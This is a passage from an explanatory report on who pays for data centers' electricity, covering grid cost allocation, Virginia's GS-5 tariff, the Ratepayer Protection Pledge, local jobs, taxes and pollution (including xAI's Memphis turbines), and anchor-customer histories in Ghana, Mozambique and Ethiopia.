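| Payment if divided by energy | $8 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Payment if the data center is charged | $0 | $0 | $20 million |

If there are 400,000 households, each pays $25 a year under the peak rule, $20 under the energy rule, and nothing if the data center pays.

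Charging a data center for a grid upgrade seems right when no other customer needs it. But most of the grid serves many customers at once, and regulators wrote their rules with that in mind. Utilities size shared lines for the busiest hour, so it is reasonable to divide their cost among customers according to peak demand.

The peak rule is also easy to avoid. If the data center runs its own generators in the busiest hour, its measured demand falls to zero and it pays nothing for the upgrade. Households then account for 1,000 of the remaining 1,600 MW, and each pays $31. Martin and Peskoe (2025), in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, point out that cutting demand at the peak can save everyone money, but only if the utility plans for it and builds a smaller grid.

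### Evidence that households have paid

Martin and Peskoe, of Harvard Law School, reviewed nearly 50 regulatory cases on data center prices and doubted utilities' assurances that other customers don't pay data centers' costs. Forty of the cases concerned special contracts between a utility and a data center. Regulators often approved these in short orders with little analysis, and readily agreed to keep the terms secret, so outsiders couldn't check whether the price covered the utility's costs.

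Oversight varies by state. Kentucky's regulator allows discounts only when a utility has spare generating capacity, and limits them to five years. It rejected one contract with a cryptocurrency company because it didn't think the contract protected other customers. Mississippi has taken away its regulators' power to review contracts between utilities and data centers.

In the paper's clearest example of a utility planning to shift costs, internal documents from a lawsuit showed that Duke Energy had offered a large customer a $325 million discount and planned to recover the money from its other customers. The large customer wasn't a data center. The case is good evidence that a utility can have the motive and the means to shift costs, but it doesn't show how often data centers benefit.

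The costs of power lines are easier to trace. In December 2023, PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing plant closures and the growth of data centers, mainly in Virginia. It assigned about 10% of the cost, or $500 million, to utilities in Maryland, using a method approved by the federal regulator. Under state regulators' formulas, Maryland's three big utilities charge households an average of 66% of transmission costs, which would come to $330 million. Neither the federal method nor the state formulas require anyone to work out which customers made the lines necessary.

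Not all of the $330 million is a subsidy, because some of the lines make up for closed power plants and PJM's simulations show benefits across the region. Maryland's consumer advocate still thinks the state is overpaying. Energy Connects' *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says* (2026) reports that the advocate complained to the federal regulator that lines built mostly for data centers in other states would cost Maryland customers $1.6 billion over a decade.

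The case for charging the data center is strongest when a line connects only that data center. *Connection Costs*, a 2025 brief from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted 130 such projects that utilities in seven states began in 2024, based on the utilities' presentations to PJM. The projects cost $4.36 billion, including $1.99 billion in Virginia and $1.30 billion in Ohio. Utilities described only six as paid for by the data center. They spread the cost of the others across all their customers.

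The Union of Concerned Scientists says that utilities passed on over $4.3 billion to customers in 2024, but this is the cost of construction, which utilities collect over decades. If they collect 12% of it each year to cover repayment, profit and taxes, customers pay about $520 million a year. If households pay half of that, it comes to $4 a year for each of the 65 million people in PJM's region, and considerably more in Virginia. The group's *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) adds the $4.3 billion to the $9.3 billion increase in capacity costs caused by data centers, but the two figures aren't comparable because customers paid the $9.3 billion in a single year.

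Data centers may also repay some of the connection costs. Martin and Peskoe describe an Ohio utility that included the cost of a data center's grid upgrades in its general transmission charges, but had a separate state tariff meant to make the data center pay for them eventually. They understand this to be fairly common. The Union of Concerned Scientists, however, cites Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility that uses revenue from data centers to lower prices only for its largest customers, even though households help pay for the lines.

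### What Virginia's auditors found

*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, is more reassuring about the past. It relied on E3's finding that data centers there were paying their share. E3's division of Dominion's costs was close to the utility's own. E3 would have assigned households 40% of generation costs, compared with Dominion's 41%, and 53% of transmission costs, compared with Dominion's 55%.

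Small differences in these percentages can involve a lot of money. Utility Dive reports that Dominion sought to recover about $1.5 billion for transmission in 2026, so two percent would be $30 million.

JLARC's comparison also grouped most data centers with other large businesses. The *Final Order* (2025) of Virginia's utility regulator, the State Corporation Commission, separates them. In 2024, Dominion earned a 6.28% return on the capital it used to serve the very large customers, mainly data centers, that it planned to move into a new class. Only outdoor lighting earned it a lower return. Dominion earned 20.75% from the large businesses that would remain in the old class. Data centers may therefore have been getting a better deal than JLARC's figures suggest, perhaps more at the expense of other large businesses than of households. These returns depend on how Dominion divides its costs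 among customer classes, and the commission has told it to develop alternative methods.

JLARC was much more worried about future costs. A typical Dominion household paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission in 2023. JLARC estimates that growth in data centers could add $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation. The lower figure assumes that Virginia meets half of the forecast demand, and the higher one assumes that it meets all of it while following the state's clean energy law. JLARC thinks that building enough to meet even half would be difficult.

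Rates may also lag behind growth. Regulators use forecasts to divide Dominion's generation costs among customer groups every two years. In JLARC's example, households pay 55% of costs during those two years, although rapid data center growth means households are responsible for only 52%.

### The terms of a large-load tariff

JLARC suggested protecting other customers by putting data centers in a separate customer class and requiring minimum payments. The Virginia State Corporation Commission has since approved the GS-5 tariff, which takes effect in January 2027.

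| Term | GS-5 |
|---|---|
| Customers covered | Demand of at least 25 MW, with average use at least 75% of the maximum |
| Contract length | 14 years, including up to four years to reach full demand |
| Minimum payment for wires | Charges on 85% of contracted demand |
| Minimum payment for generation | Charges on 60% of contracted demand |
| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW, up to 70% less for customers with good credit; Dominion releases one-fourteenth each year |
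| Exit fee | The minimum payments left in the contract |
| Reducing contracted demand | Up to 20% free with three years' notice; another 30% if another customer takes it over |

The contract and collateral rules apply only to customers who sign up from 2027 on. Customers that Dominion already served before 2016 are exempt from minimum payments.

Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers* gives the typical size of Dominion's data center customers as 300 MW, up from 13 MW in 2013. Suppose the plants and wires for a 300 MW data center cost $100 million a year, of which $60 million is for generation and $40 million for wires. If the data center uses everything it contracted for, its charges cover the full amount. Its minimum payment is

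0.60 × $60 million + 0.85 × $40 million = $70 million a year

The table shows what happens if it uses half as much as planned, or closes after five years with nine left on its contract.

| What happens | Cost to recover | Data center pays | Left for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the planned use for a year, no minimum payment | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Half the planned use for a year, under GS-5 | $100 million | $70 million | $30 million |
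| Closes and pays the exit fee | $900 million | $630 million | $270 million |
| Closes and can't pay, full collateral | $900 million | $289 million | $611 million |
| Closes and can't pay, collateral cut by 70% | $900 million | $87 million | $813 million |

The tariff clearly helps, but other customers still bear much of the risk. The case in the last row should be rare, since Dominion reduces the collateral only for customers with good credit.

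Dominion could also reduce the loss by selling the spare power or giving the connection to another data center. That would probably be easy if one company failed while the industry was growing. It would be much harder if overall demand for AI fell, because many data centers might close at once and few others would want their connections. JLARC notes that a few companies account for much of the industry, so one company's decision could have a large effect.

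The 14-year contract is also shorter than the 20 to 40 years over which utilities recover the cost of new plants and lines. A data center can leave without a fee when its contract ends, even if other customers still have decades of payments to make. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, wanted 20-year contracts.

Regulators can also limit the risk by not charging customers for speculative projects. In the same order, the commission refused to base rates on all of Dominion's forecast spending for data centers. It counted only projects with signed service agreements or construction authorizations that were signed or pending. Dominion can ask for more later if the other projects go ahead.

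A tariff like this protects only the utility's own customers. AEP Ohio proposed a similar one, with a minimum payment of 85% for at least 12 years. According to Martin and Peskoe, neighboring utilities objected that their customers could still bear some of the costs. If AEP built regional lines for data centers that never arrived, PJM would divide part of the cost among all its utilities, and AEP's share wouldn't rise to match its spending.

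### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to build, bring or buy new power for their data centers, to pay for all the grid upgrades they need, and to keep paying for both "whether they use the electricity or not". They also promised to hire and train local workers and, where possible, to make backup generators available during shortages.

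This commitment goes further than GS-5. In the example above, a company that kept the pledge would pay the full $100 million a year even if it used only half the power. But the pledge has no penalties or deadlines, and no test of whether a power plant is new. Companies are to "voluntarily negotiate" their rates with utilities and states. A presidential proclamation published by GovInfo says the companies "guarantee" that data centers won't raise household electricity costs, but a household whose bill goes up has no remedy under the pledge.

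The promises become enforceable only when a utility puts them in a contract or a regulator puts them in a tariff. Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) similarly says that state and local regulators will have to do this work.

In July, President Trump extended the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power providers. EPA (2026) claims it now covers 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. SAFE, an energy security group, welcomed the change because utilities and governors help shape electricity rates. This is an improvement, but a utility that signs doesn't change anyone's bill until regulators approve new rates.

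Eight days after the expansion, Virginia's regulator issued a binding order. Dominion must now charge data centers and other large customers directly for the substations and lines that connect them to the grid, Utility Dive reports. In the example of the $20 million upgrade, households would then pay nothing. Amazon and Google, which had signed the pledge, asked for the payments to be voluntary, but the regulator made them mandatory.

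The commission also amended the formula that allocates other transmission costs according to demand in twelve peak periods. This cut a proposed increase for a typical household from $2.90 a month to $0.94. The commission gave Dominion 90 days to propose a detailed policy on connection costs, and left open whether data centers should also pay directly for larger lines farther from their sites.

### Higher wholesale prices

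Charging data centers for lines and plants doesn't stop their demand from raising wholesale prices for everyone else, as it has in PJM, the regional electricity market that includes Virginia. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's research agency, warned that even putting data centers in a separate customer class might not protect anyone from higher energy prices. It added that slowing growth in Virginia might not help either, because companies could build elsewhere in PJM and raise prices across the same market.

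Martin and Peskoe argue that state regulators could charge data centers for these increases, though they rarely do. If a data center using 1 TWh a year raises other customers' power costs by $30 million, the utility would have to recover this by adding 3 cents per kWh to the data center's price. This would protect the utility's own customers, but Virginia's regulators have no way to make a Virginia data center compensate households in New Jersey.

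New supply could help everyone in the market, because the wholesale price need not rise if a company adds enough generation at the same time as its demand and the grid can deliver it. Promises of new power plants may therefore matter more to most households than promises about grid upgrades. So far, little new supply has appeared in PJM's auctions.

The EPA says the White House and mid-Atlantic governors agreed in January 2026 to seek over $15 billion of new generation through PJM, with data centers paying for the generation built for them. PJM has since delayed its emergency purchase of capacity, and any new plants will take years to build.

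## Local records of jobs, taxes and pollution

A place that hosts a data center may gain jobs and tax revenue even if its residents' electricity bills don't fall. It may also get exhaust from backup generators or an on-site gas plant, and the tax revenue often goes to different people than those who breathe the exhaust. Payroll records, county budgets and air measurements help show how the jobs, revenue and pollution are distributed.

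### Jobs and wages

Many job forecasts come from input-output models. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that these models count the jobs at the site, then add jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on the workers' spending. If a site employs 200 people and the multiplier is 3, the forecast is 600 jobs in total. These are gross figures, so they don't subtract the jobs the same people would have had anyway.

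Payroll records allow a better test. Bahar and Wright's *New evidence on data center employment effects*, published by Brookings, covers about 1,500 American data centers and 52 announced but canceled projects. It compares places that got a large data center with places that nearly did. Over the following decade, data-processing employment rose by 56% and telecommunications employment by 43%. These increases amount to only 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages didn't change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5%.

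An earlier version of their work, in the trade magazine Site Selection, used weighted combinations of other counties as the comparison. It reported gains of 4 to 5% in all private employment, 11% in construction and 3 to 4% in wages. The wage gain disappeared after they expanded the sample and revised the analysis. Canceled sites make a good comparison because developers had considered them suitable, but they are few, and a place that lost a project for lack of power may differ in other ways.

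Yue and Zeng, whose study also found higher electricity prices in some counties, report larger gains. According to Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*, employment rises by about 3.5% and wages by 5% when a data center opens. In a county with 100,000 jobs, that would be 3,500 jobs, far more than the study's typical 10 MW data center is likely to create, so some of the increase probably reflects growth that would have happened anyway. The financial news site Benzinga reports that metropolitan counties got most of the gains in the study and many rural counties got little.

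Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, separate construction jobs from permanent ones more clearly. They followed about 3,100 counties from 1995 to 2020 and predicted data center growth from two older features, distance to long-haul fiber and the number of college-educated city residents in 1980. The estimated effect on construction employment was about eight times as large over the first 10 years as over the full 25. Data-processing employment showed no significant gain over the first 15 years, but over 25 years it rose by nearly 30% for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue.

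The same growth in revenue went with 3.9% more total employment. When Alvarez and colleagues compared only counties within the same state, the increase fell to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant. Educated cities also grew after 1980 for many reasons besides data centers, so even the smaller figure may be too high. Total wages on tax returns rose by 5.9%, but so did the number of returns, leaving wages per return almost unchanged. This fits Bahar and Wright's finding that data centers bring some jobs without raising pay.

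Georgia Tech notes that a large facility often costs over $1 billion. If a $1 billion facility creates 100 to 200 lasting jobs, that is one job for every $5 million to $10 million. Jobs per megawatt depend heavily on a site's size. The same 100 to 200 jobs would be 10 to 20 per MW at a 10 MW site, but only 0.3 to 0.7 at 300 MW, the typical size of Dominion's data center customers. These ratios are rough because Bahar and Wright's estimate covers sites of many sizes, most of which predate the largest AI campuses.

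Higher home prices help owners and hurt people who rent or want to buy. A 2 to 5% increase adds $10,000 to $25,000 to the value of a $500,000 home. If rents rise by the same percentage, a tenant paying $2,000 a month would pay another $480 to $1,200 a year, with no raise to cover it.

### Loudoun County's tax gains

Tax revenue is a stronger argument for hosting data centers than jobs. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centers than any other American county, and it taxes the equipment inside them every year. The local newspaper Blue Ridge Leader reports that the equipment tax rate will stay at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value through 2027. The rate for homes is $0.805 per $100.

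Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* equates one cent on the county's property tax rate with $17.3 million. Data center equipment assessed at $1 billion brings in $41.5 million a year, the same amount as 2.4 cents on that rate. If the county used all of it to hold the rate down, the owner of a $700,000 home would save $168 a year.

Residents also benefit from a lower vehicle tax, which Loudoun is cutting to $3.09 per $100 of assessed value in 2026 and $2.94 in 2027. The owner of a car assessed at $30,000 will pay $882 in 2027, while a data center owner will pay $1,245 on equipment of the same value. Some of the revenue can pay for services instead, and the 2026 proposal added 240 county positions. The average homeowner's tax bill will still rise by about $141 in 2026 because homes are worth more.

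Neighboring Prince William County, which also hosts data centers, cut its home tax rate from $0.906 to $0.865, according to the county's *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget*. The average household will pay $56 less. An official in Louisa County, Virginia, told Cville Right Now that he preferred rebates for residents because a lower property tax rate also applies to commercial buildings, including data centers.

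Relying on this revenue is risky because servers lose value quickly. If companies stop replacing them, the tax base shrinks within a few years. Loudoun's 2026 proposal included $47.7 million for a fund that protects the county against swings in data center revenue. The Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group, wants the county to stop becoming more dependent on data center taxes and to use the "excess" to reduce new debt (*FY 2027 Budget Overview*, 2026).

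### How a county can gain while the state loses

Virginia exempts data centers from sales tax on their equipment. Brookings puts the cost at about $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, or roughly $180 per resident. The state would have collected this tax once, at purchase, while Loudoun County taxes equipment for as long as a company owns it.

Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers and would normally owe 6% sales tax. The exemption saves it $60 million. If the county values the servers at 50% of their cost in the first year, and that share falls by 10 percentage points a year to 10% in the fifth, the company pays the county about $62 million over five years at Loudoun's rate.

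If the company would have built in Virginia anyway, the exemption gives it $60 million and adds nothing to the county's revenue. If the company would otherwise have gone to Ohio, the state gives up nothing and the county gains $62 million. Counting only these two taxes, the exemption pays for itself if it changes the company's decision about half the time.

Bahar and Wright doubt that incentives determine the location of hyperscale data centers, which large technology companies build for their own use. Incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with these sites, and power, land and fiber matter more to the choice of location. In counties where landlords build data centers and rent out the space, incentives equal 62% of investment. They may matter more there, but those sites create the fewest jobs.

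Taxpayers across Virginia share the cost of the exemption, but only counties with data centers collect property tax on them. A resident of a poor rural county with no data centers may therefore help finance lower taxes or better schools in Loudoun.

### Turning pollution into deaths and dollars

Nobody can identify a particular death as the result of a data center's electricity use, so researchers estimate deaths with models. They start with the pollution that power plants and generators emit. An air model then estimates where the pollution goes, including the fine particles that form from nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide as they drift downwind. Combining this with population data gives people's exposure, and studies of pollution and mortality supply the number of deaths:

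extra deaths = population × normal death rate × (1 − e^(−β × extra pollution))

COBRA, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) screening model, uses a coefficient, β, for how strongly the death rate responds to fine particles, measured in micrograms per cubic meter. Its values for β are 0.00639 and 0.01133. If 1 million adults have a normal death rate of 1% a year, and exhaust adds 0.1 micrograms of fine particles to each cubic meter of the air they breathe, these values give 6.4 and 11.3 extra deaths a year.

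Economists then put a value on the risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the pollution in the example does $64 million to $113 million of damage a year. COBRA adds the cost of illnesses such as asthma.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) used COBRA to estimate the damage from American data centers in *Health-Informed Computing*, first released as *The Unpaid Toll*. They assumed that each data center is responsible for an average share of the pollution from power plants in its region, and that backup generators emit 10% of what their permits allow. Virginia's generators emitted about 7% of their permitted amount in 2023. The paper estimates that data centers caused $6.7 billion of damage and 433 deaths in 2023, with power plants accounting for 92% of the cost. It projects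 $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion of damage in 2028, depending on how fast data centers grow.

| Study and year covered | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 2023 | 433 | $6.7 billion |
| Han and colleagues, 2028 | 705 to 1,262 | $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 (grid power only) | 650 | – |
| Muller, 2025 (grid power only) | – | $25 billion, of which about $5 billion is air pollution |

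Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, found more deaths because they modeled which plants generated data centers' power, instead of assigning an average share. If a region gets 40% of its electricity from fossil fuels but burns more gas and coal whenever demand rises, the average share understates the pollution data centers add. Their method is better for estimating what would have happened in 2023 without data centers. In the long run, data centers also affect which plants companies build or close.

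Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, criticizes Han and colleagues for using old, state-level data on electricity use, and instead uses figures for about 2,800 individual data centers. Greenhouse gases account for 80% of the $25 billion in damage he estimates. The total falls to $9.9 billion if a ton of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage instead of $190. He estimates that air pollution does about 2 cents of damage per kWh, compared with 3.8 cents from Han and colleagues.

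Han and colleagues based their estimate on emissions data that reflect regulations as of May 2018. Former EPA staff warn that recent rollbacks of environmental rules could make the true damage higher, according to Business Report's *Former EPA officials warn of health risks from US data center surge*. The damage could also be lower if power plants have become cleaner than the data predicted. Han and colleagues call the national burden modest, at 1.3% of the damage from burning fuel in power plants, factories and buildings.

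Muller also calculates that if AI raises GDP by 0.5%, the pollution damage from AI would equal only 2.4% of the gain. But the people who breathe the pollution may receive little of that gain.

### Who gains and who breathes the exhaust around Loudoun

Han and colleagues estimated the health cost of Virginia's data center backup generators county by county. Their figures cover generators across the state because the model doesn't separate Loudoun's.

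| Household | Share of Loudoun's data center taxes | Health cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Loudoun homeowner | Lower home and vehicle taxes, more services | $30 |
| Loudoun renter | Lower vehicle taxes, more services | $30 |
| Fairfax City, Virginia | None | $100 |
| Montgomery County, Maryland | None | $47 |

The health costs are dollar values placed on small risks of illness and death, not bills. If emissions were 7% of the permitted amount, the Loudoun figure would be about $21. A Loudoun homeowner probably gains overall, since equipment assessed at $1 billion is enough to save the owner of a $700,000 home $168 a year. A household in Montgomery County bears more of the pollution and gets none of Loudoun's property tax revenue.

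Pollution from power plants reaches still farther. Han and colleagues found some of the highest pollution costs per household in West Virginia, partly because its coal plants supply data centers in Virginia. Chen and colleagues found that deaths from the pollution often occur outside the places that host the data centers.

County averages don't show how effects differ among residents. COBRA assumes the same air quality throughout Loudoun, so it can't show whether people living beside the generators are poorer than the rest of the county. The budget figures don't break down the tax savings by income either. A family renting an apartment next to a data center could easily lose overall while the average Loudoun household gains.

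### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data center called Colossus 1 in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and ran it partly on gas turbines. *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposes the project, says aerial photographs showed 35 turbines there in April 2025, when the site had no air permit. The county permitted 15 turbines in July, after xAI had removed the others.

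In an early study, *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues calculated that the turbines raised fine particles in nearby neighborhoods by about 1%, and they found no significant change in satellite data. Their calculation relied on emissions reported by the company and assumed normal operation. University of Tennessee researchers working for TIME found that average nitrogen dioxide rose by 3%, while peaks near the site rose by 79%. The city also commissioned two days of tests. According to MLK50, a local news site, the city called the results both "only a snapshot in time" and "definitive and reassuring", but two days of tests are too few to justify the second description.

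The evidence for the second data center, Colossus 2, is much stronger. Its turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and had a capacity of about 1.5 GW by May 2026. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite readings with those from the same days and hours in the two previous years. Nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines rose by about half from April to July, relative to the surrounding area. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations since 2020. The increase stretched downwind and grew as xAI added turbines. Two nearby power plants emitted far too little to explain it.

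Satellites measure the nitrogen dioxide in a column of air, so this doesn't mean that people at street level breathed 50% more of it. An official nitrogen dioxide monitor would have settled the question, but the affected area has none.

About 116,000 people live in the area where Qiang and colleagues found the largest increases. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorized the turbines. About 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line, compared with poverty rates of 18% and 10% in the two surrounding counties. Many already breathed polluted air. Stephenson (2026), in *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed*, reports that residents' monitors in one neighborhood recorded an average of over 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter that winter, against a federal annual standard of 9. Those monitors can't distinguish xAI's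 exhaust from factory and traffic pollution.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million, with 82% of the deaths outside Mississippi. Using a different mortality study raises the estimate to 8.5 deaths. Both figures leave out ozone, childhood asthma and the particles that the turbines emit directly.

Nearly all of the damage comes from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Over 30 years, fitting it to new turbines would prevent damage worth about 1.5 times its cost. But Mississippi would get only 18% of that benefit, which is less than 30% of the equipment's cost. A state that considers only its own residents therefore has little reason to require it.

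In July 2025, Mississippi's regulator told xAI that its gas turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than a year. According to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, the EPA restated in January 2026 that such turbines need permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April, and xAI replied that it had relied on the state's decision. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department intervened on the company's side and that the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security.

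Judge Debra Brown ruled in October that the government could join the case but couldn't end it, according to *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (The Dispute Index, 2026). *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she then rejected the claim that the turbines were exempt as mobile sources. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI they were exempt, but held that its view didn't bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI is liable.

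In March 2026, a month before the NAACP sued, Mississippi approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls, which xAI expects to finish in early 2027. Even with these controls, the turbines would cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year, according to a study that the Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned and describes in *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026).

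Residents of Southaven have also sued over noise, which they say disturbs their sleep and lowers the value of their homes. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that the companies have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims.

Memphis gets some infrastructure and tax revenue in return. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI was spending $35 million on a substation and $80 million on a water recycling plant. The city council voted to reserve 25% of the tax revenue from xAI for the neighborhoods closest to its facilities, so some of the people exposed to the exhaust should benefit from that revenue. The council has no claim on property taxes from the Southaven power plant, which is in Mississippi.

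## Case histories of large power users in poorer countries

Long before AI, governments hoped that one big customer could help bring electricity to everyone else. Where most people use little electricity, a bank may not finance a power plant until a smelter, mine or data center signs a long contract to buy its power. The plant's spare power, lines or revenue can then help supply other people. The World Bank's *Mining companies can help turn on the lights across Sub-Saharan Africa* (2015) makes this case for mines, which it calls "anchor customers".

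Suppose a dam costs $120 million a year to repay and run, and produces 3 TWh. Households and small businesses would buy only 0.5 TWh at first, so on their own they would have to pay 24 cents per kWh. If a smelter buys 2 TWh at 5 cents, it pays $100 million, the others pay 4 cents, and 0.5 TWh is left for new customers. If the smelter bargains its price down to 3 cents, the others must pay 12 cents or taxpayers must make up the difference.

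Twelve cents is lower than 24, but nobody would have built so large a dam without the smelter. The fair comparison is with a smaller plant sized for local demand, which might have supplied everyone else for 10 cents.

For an anchor customer to widen access, four things have to be true:

1. The plant produces more than the large customer uses, even in dry years.
2. Lines carry the rest to towns and villages, and homes there have connections.
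3. The large customer pays at least what its supply costs.
4. The utility or the government spends the revenue on connecting people.

In a country where everyone already has electricity, the benefit would have to come through lower bills instead.

### Ghana: the Akosombo dam and the VALCO smelter

In the early 1960s, Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, wanted to dam the Volta River. He invited the American industrialist Edgar Kaiser to set up an aluminum smelter, the Volta Aluminium Company (VALCO), to buy the power. According to Modern Ghana's *Deep silence over Valco subsidy*, VALCO guaranteed that it would buy half of the dam's output for 30 years.

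The guarantee helped secure the money. The World Bank lent $47 million in 1962 at 5.75% interest, and British and American agencies lent another $51 million. The project included four generating units with a total capacity of 588 MW, and lines to the smelter, several mines and the public utility. The World Bank (1967) put the cost at $139.2 million, less than first expected. This figure excluded about $23 million of other spending, mainly extra costs of resettling people whose land the reservoir would flood.

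The price was less favorable to Ghana. The World Bank had calculated that VALCO needed to pay 4.5 mills per kWh (a mill is a tenth of a cent) and everyone else 15 mills. Kaiser insisted on 2.5, and the final price was close to that. If VALCO used half of the 588 MW around the clock, it would pay $6.4 million a year at 2.5 mills, or 4.6% of the project's cost, compared with $11.6 million at 4.5 mills. Smelters are cheaper to supply than homes because they take a steady amount of power at high voltage and need no local wires, but this doesn't explain why VALCO should pay less than the rate the World Bank thought necessary.

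The dam had plenty of spare power at first. In January 1967, a month before the smelter was due to start, the public utility drew 55 MW and the mines 26 MW, together 14% of the dam's capacity. Sales to the utility were well below the World Bank's forecast. The smelter soon took about 60% of the output, but Ghana could still have supplied many more homes if they had been connected and could have paid.

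Access to electricity grew slowly. The *Guide to Electric Power in Ghana* estimates that in the mid-2000s, almost 40 years after the dam opened, 45 to 47% of Ghanaians had grid electricity. The share was 15 to 17% in rural areas and about 4% in the rural savannah. Oxford Business Group's *Balance of power* reports that access reached 64% in 2012 and about 72% in 2015, with 50% in rural areas. By then VALCO accounted for only 6% of national demand.

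The government's commitment to universal access probably contributed more to the later growth than the smelter's contract did. The Center for Global Development's *Electricity Situation in Ghana* describes severe power crises during this growth, as demand outgrew supply. Still, the dam gave Ghana a large source of cheap power and a high-voltage network that it could extend later. Without VALCO, Ghana would probably have waited much longer for both.

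### Mozambique: the Cahora Bassa dam and the Mozal smelter

Portugal built the Cahora Bassa dam in the 1970s, when it still ruled Mozambique, mainly to sell power to South Africa. Mozal, an aluminum smelter near Maputo, opened in 2000. Its history is therefore a test of whether a large customer for an existing dam helps other people.

The Mozal smelter needs about 950 MW, or 8.3 TWh a year. AT News' *South32 to Halt Mozal Aluminium Operations in 2026 Over Power Supply Uncertainty* says it used nearly half of Mozambique's electricity and contributed about 3% of GDP. Excluding the smelter therefore lowers Moss's figure for Mozambique from 490 kWh per person to roughly 250 kWh. Most of the smelter's power came from Cahora Bassa, and South Africa's state utility, Eskom, made up any shortfall, according to BusinessTech's *Australian mining giant shuts down international operation after failed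 talks with Eskom* (2026).

Roughly a third of Mozambicans had electricity in the early 2020s, up from under a tenth when the Mozal aluminium smelter opened. The smelter may have contributed through taxes, but its power supply did little to connect homes. Power from the Cahora Bassa dam, in the northwest, has long reached Maputo through South Africa's grid because Mozambique lacked its own line from the dam to the capital.

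The Mozal aluminium smelter's electricity contract ended in March 2026, after six years of talks about the price. AlCircle's *Mozal's power lifeline hangs by a thread as shutdown clock ticks* describes a proposal to supply it with 350 MW from Cahora Bassa and 600 MW from Eskom. A Mozambican minister, Inocêncio Impissa, objected that the rates suggested for Mozal would not cover the cost of producing and transporting the power. Mozal's main owner, the Australian company South32, considered Eskom's power unaffordable, according to Business Day's *South32 puts Mozal Aluminium on care and maintenance amid power woes* (2026). Both complaints could be justified, because a smelter may be profitable only at a power price below its supplier's costs.

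Mining Weekly's *South32 Mozambique smelter pause threatens jobs, Eskom earnings* reports that drought limited how much future supply Cahora Bassa could offer, which made agreement harder. South32 shut the smelter in March, ending most of about 5,000 jobs and putting thousands more at risk among suppliers. In July it was still shut, and the closure had cost the company $117 million, according to allAfrica's *South32 Recorded Costs of 117 Million Dollars As Result of Mozal Shutdown* (2026).

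The dam's operator did well without the smelter. In the first half of 2026 it generated 6,399 GWh, 13% more than a year earlier, and made a profit of more than $115 million (allAfrica's *HCB Exceeds Its Energy Production Targets* (2026)). Its revenue of $263 million works out at about 4 cents per kWh. The operator evidently found other buyers, so by 2026 it no longer depended on the smelter. By July the reservoir had recovered to 56% of its usable capacity (RTP's *Barragem moçambicana de Cahora Bassa recupera após anos de seca* (2026)).

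The 350 MW offered to Mozal would provide about 90 kWh a year for each of Mozambique's roughly 35 million people. Homes without a connection can't use any of it, so for now the power is more likely to be exported. The government could choose to spend the export revenue on connections.

### Ethiopia: hydropower for bitcoin miners

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to process transactions in the digital currency. Their buildings resemble data centers, and they look for very cheap electricity. Ethiopia had cheap power, especially after the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam began operating. The state-owned generating company, Ethiopian Electric Power (EEP), offered miners a flat rate of 3.14 cents per kWh, and nearly 30 firms came, according to Capital Newspaper's *EEP ends low-cost tariff for Cryptocurrency miners* (2025).

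According to Addis Fortune (2025), crypto miners used 27% of Ethiopia's electricity production in fiscal year 2024/25, or about 6.8 TWh. Ethiopian Electric Power (EEP) earned about $220 million from them, which matches the flat rate. A year later, mining brought in 50.37 billion birr, or over $300 million, about 35% of EEP's revenue. Capital Newspaper's *El Niño drought threatens Ethiopian power supply to crypto miners* (2026) reports 39 contracts and says 31 of the companies are fully operating.

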